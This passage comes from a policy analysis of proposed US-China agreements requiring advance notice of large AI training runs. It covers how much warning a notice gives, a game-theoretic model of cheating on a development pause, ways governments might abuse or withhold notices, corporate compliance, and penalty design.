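Beijing would learn less from an American notice than Washington would from a Chinese one, because journalists, court cases and company announcements already reveal a good deal about American AI projects. During the Cold War the same imbalance led the United States to favour cooperative monitoring and the more closed Soviet Union to resist it. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials have defended AI safety talks as a way for Washington to gain insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities.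 Chinese officials would therefore have reason to expect Washington to use training notices for the same purpose.

### Whether the warning comes in time

A government that receives a training notice has to act on it, whereas an officer who receives a launch notice only has to stay calm. If the notice came a month before a 90-day run, the government would have 120 days before the run ended, enough to ask questions or strengthen its defences against cyberattacks. *The Closing Window* suggests that information about a rival's progress would also help governments decide when to restrain development together. They would be unlikely to negotiate joint restraint within 120 days, however.

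The easiest response to another country's declaration is to speed up one's own program. That would hurt the country that gave honest notice, unless its rival was already going as fast as it could.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) calculates how long a country would have to react if its rival broke an AI agreement. The agreement it models is a pause in which both countries stop making their AI more capable but continue safety research. One country is six months behind the other. Both keep adding chips, and their computing power doubles every six months. Research speeds up more slowly, because four times the computing power only doubles its pace.

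If the lagging country secretly resumes work on the first day of the pause, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. Most of its early progress comes from copying the leader's ideas, and this slows down as there is less left to copy. If it waits a year before cheating, it has more chips and needs only 8.6 months. After two years it needs 5.7 months. The gap between the two countries does not change while it waits, but the leader has less time to discover the breach and respond.

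Gan then asks how much monitoring would deter cheating. The pause is worth 2.5 to each country, a secret advance that goes unanswered is worth 3.2, and an open race is worth 1.0. A cheat that is caught in time ends up in the open race. Cheating stops paying when the chance of being caught in time reaches 32%, because a 68% chance of 3.2 and a 32% chance of 1.0 are together worth about 2.5. As the response window shrinks, monitors have to work faster to keep that chance the same:

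required detection rate per month = 0.383 ÷ response window in months

The 0.383 is ln(2.2 ÷ 1.5), where 2.2 is the value of an unanswered secret advance and 1.5 is the value of the pause, both measured relative to an open race. Monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27 times the detection rate. Neither country will accept a reduction larger than the 1.5 it gains by pausing instead of racing, so the highest detection rate they will accept is 1.5 ÷ 27, or about 0.056 a month.

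| Months into the pause | Response window | Detection rate required | Worth the cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | No |

The required rate rises above 0.056 when the window falls to 6.9 months, 18.9 months into the pause. After that, the burden of monitoring strong enough to prevent cheating outweighs the benefit of the pause. The AI Futures Project has proposed a five-year pause.

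Gan makes clear that the date depends heavily on the chosen numbers, and no evidence supports the values assigned to each outcome. The pause remains worthwhile until month 31.8 if monitoring costs half as much, but is never worth starting if it costs twice as much. A follower with as many chips as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, and those two countries could not start a pause even at the original monitoring cost. The model also assumes that monitors never raise a false alarm, and it leaves out the risk of espionage that Coe and Vaynman describe. If inspections also exposed secrets, the pause would stop being worthwhile sooner.

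Gan's 18.9 months is therefore not an estimate of how long a notice agreement would last. Under a notice agreement, both countries keep developing AI, and a country violates the agreement by not declaring a run that would otherwise be allowed. The main deterrent in the model is a return to open racing, which would not deter a country that was already racing.

The effect of growing computing power does carry over. As clusters grow, an honest notice becomes more valuable and a missing one does more damage. A cluster of 100,000 chips that doubled every six months would have 400,000 chips after a year and could finish a run of 10^26 operations in about a week instead of 29 days. An intelligence service that discovered the run on its third day would have about four days before it finished, while a notice filed 30 days before the start would still give 30 days' warning.

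### How governments could abuse the notices

Failing to declare a run is the most obvious abuse, and governments would be most tempted to do it for their most important runs. A government could build a reputation for honesty by declaring nine routine runs accurately, then conceal an important tenth.

Understating a run's size is safer than concealing the run. The developer of the 90-day run on 100,000 chips could declare 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP instead of 3.1 × 10^26. That would imply the chips ran at 25% of their peak speed instead of 40%, which an analyst might blame on technical problems. But the developer would gain little, since the rival would still know when and where the run was happening. A developer would gain more by passing off training as everyday service to users and sending no notice. Splitting a run into parts below the threshold would have the same effect unless the rules added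 the parts together.

A government could also send too many notices. If each notice allows a 14-day start window, 26 of them cover 364 days of the year. Every real run would then be announced, but the recipient could not tell which notices to take seriously. The agreement could limit this by barring any cluster from appearing in two open notices, because a country would run out of clusters to name. It could also require a fixed starting date from any country that cancelled more than, say, half of its announced runs.

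Finally, a government might withhold notices during an unrelated dispute, as Russia did under New START. Other governments could not distinguish such a protest from an attempt to conceal a run, so a government with something to hide could use a dispute as cover. National law could reduce the damage by requiring developers to keep preparing notices and storing records during the dispute, so that the government could hand over the missing notices afterward. They would arrive too late to serve as warnings, but a refusal to provide them would be some evidence that the government had concealed a run.

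### What changes when companies declare

Governments announce launches of their own missiles but, as Lawfare points out, private companies develop most frontier AI. A notice of a training run would therefore depend on the company telling its government the truth and the government passing it on.

A company might hide a run from its own government to protect its plans from competitors or to avoid delay. Ordinary penalties can deter this if they are large enough. The 90-day run uses 216 million chip-hours and would cost about $430 million at an assumed two dollars per chip-hour. A fine of €15 million, the fixed amount in EU law, would look like a minor expense by comparison. A fine set as a percentage of worldwide turnover, or the loss of access to rented chips, would be harder to ignore. The cloud company should face its own penalty for a false report, so that a developer hiding a run on rented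 chips would need help from a company that also risked punishment.

Fines are useless if the government itself wants the run kept secret, because it won't enforce them. But the government would still need the company's staff, and perhaps a cloud provider and foreign investors, to keep quiet, whereas a military program can use people already sworn to secrecy. Private ownership therefore makes state-sponsored concealment riskier, at least in countries where employees can safely talk to a journalist or a foreign official. Private ownership should also make some checks easier to accept. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be less dangerous at sites owned by civilian firms with no role in national security, though that advantage disappears once the same clusters do military work.

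### Penalties that a government would fear

Whether a government stays honest depends on what it would gain from secrecy and what it would lose if caught, both compared with honest declaration. Gan's calculation of when cheating stops paying can be written in a general form:

required chance of being caught = gain from secrecy ÷ (gain from secrecy + loss if caught)

In Gan's example the gain is 0.7 and the loss is 1.5, which gives the 32%. Under a notice agreement with no penalties, a country caught hiding a run would lose little except its rival's notices. If that loss were a tenth of what it gained from secrecy, deterring it would require a 91% chance of being caught, which is far higher than anyone can promise for a hidden cluster. A penalty that made the loss three times the gain would lower the required chance to 25%.

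The most likely penalty for withholding notices is that the other side stops sending them too. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, argue that states keep agreements mainly because they fear a response in kind, and that whether an agreement is legally binding makes little difference. They cite a study of 48 wars in which one side's violations of the laws of war almost always led to violations by the other. For training notices, though, this threat is weak against a country that is ahead in AI, because it cares less about hearing from the country behind it.

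Daley therefore proposes graduated consequences, such as stricter inspections or the suspension of reciprocal market access. This matters because some violations will be accidents. Lamberth and Scharre recall that Germany and Britain at first held back from bombing each other's cities in the Second World War. In August 1940 German bombers hit central London by mistake, Britain bombed Berlin in return, and the restraint collapsed. A late notice or a run that slightly exceeded its estimate should lead to a question, and only a large concealed run should put market access at risk.

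Governments also have to be willing to impose the penalty. National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a think tank critical of arms control, complains that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the agreement. New START partly supports this complaint. The United States did retaliate, but it kept sending its own notices for three months after Russia stopped. A 90-day training run would have finished by then. Before the first dispute, the two governments would need to agree on the penalties and the deadlines for imposing them, because a slow response would reward the country that hid its run.

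Some analysts would begin without penalties. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends that technical experts from the two countries regularly exchange information and research, without trading concessions. It would leave restrictions until some trust had returned. Voluntary notices could likewise start with runs that both countries already expected to become public. This would give officials practice in sending and reading notices, but it would not test whether either government would declare a run it had good reason to hide.
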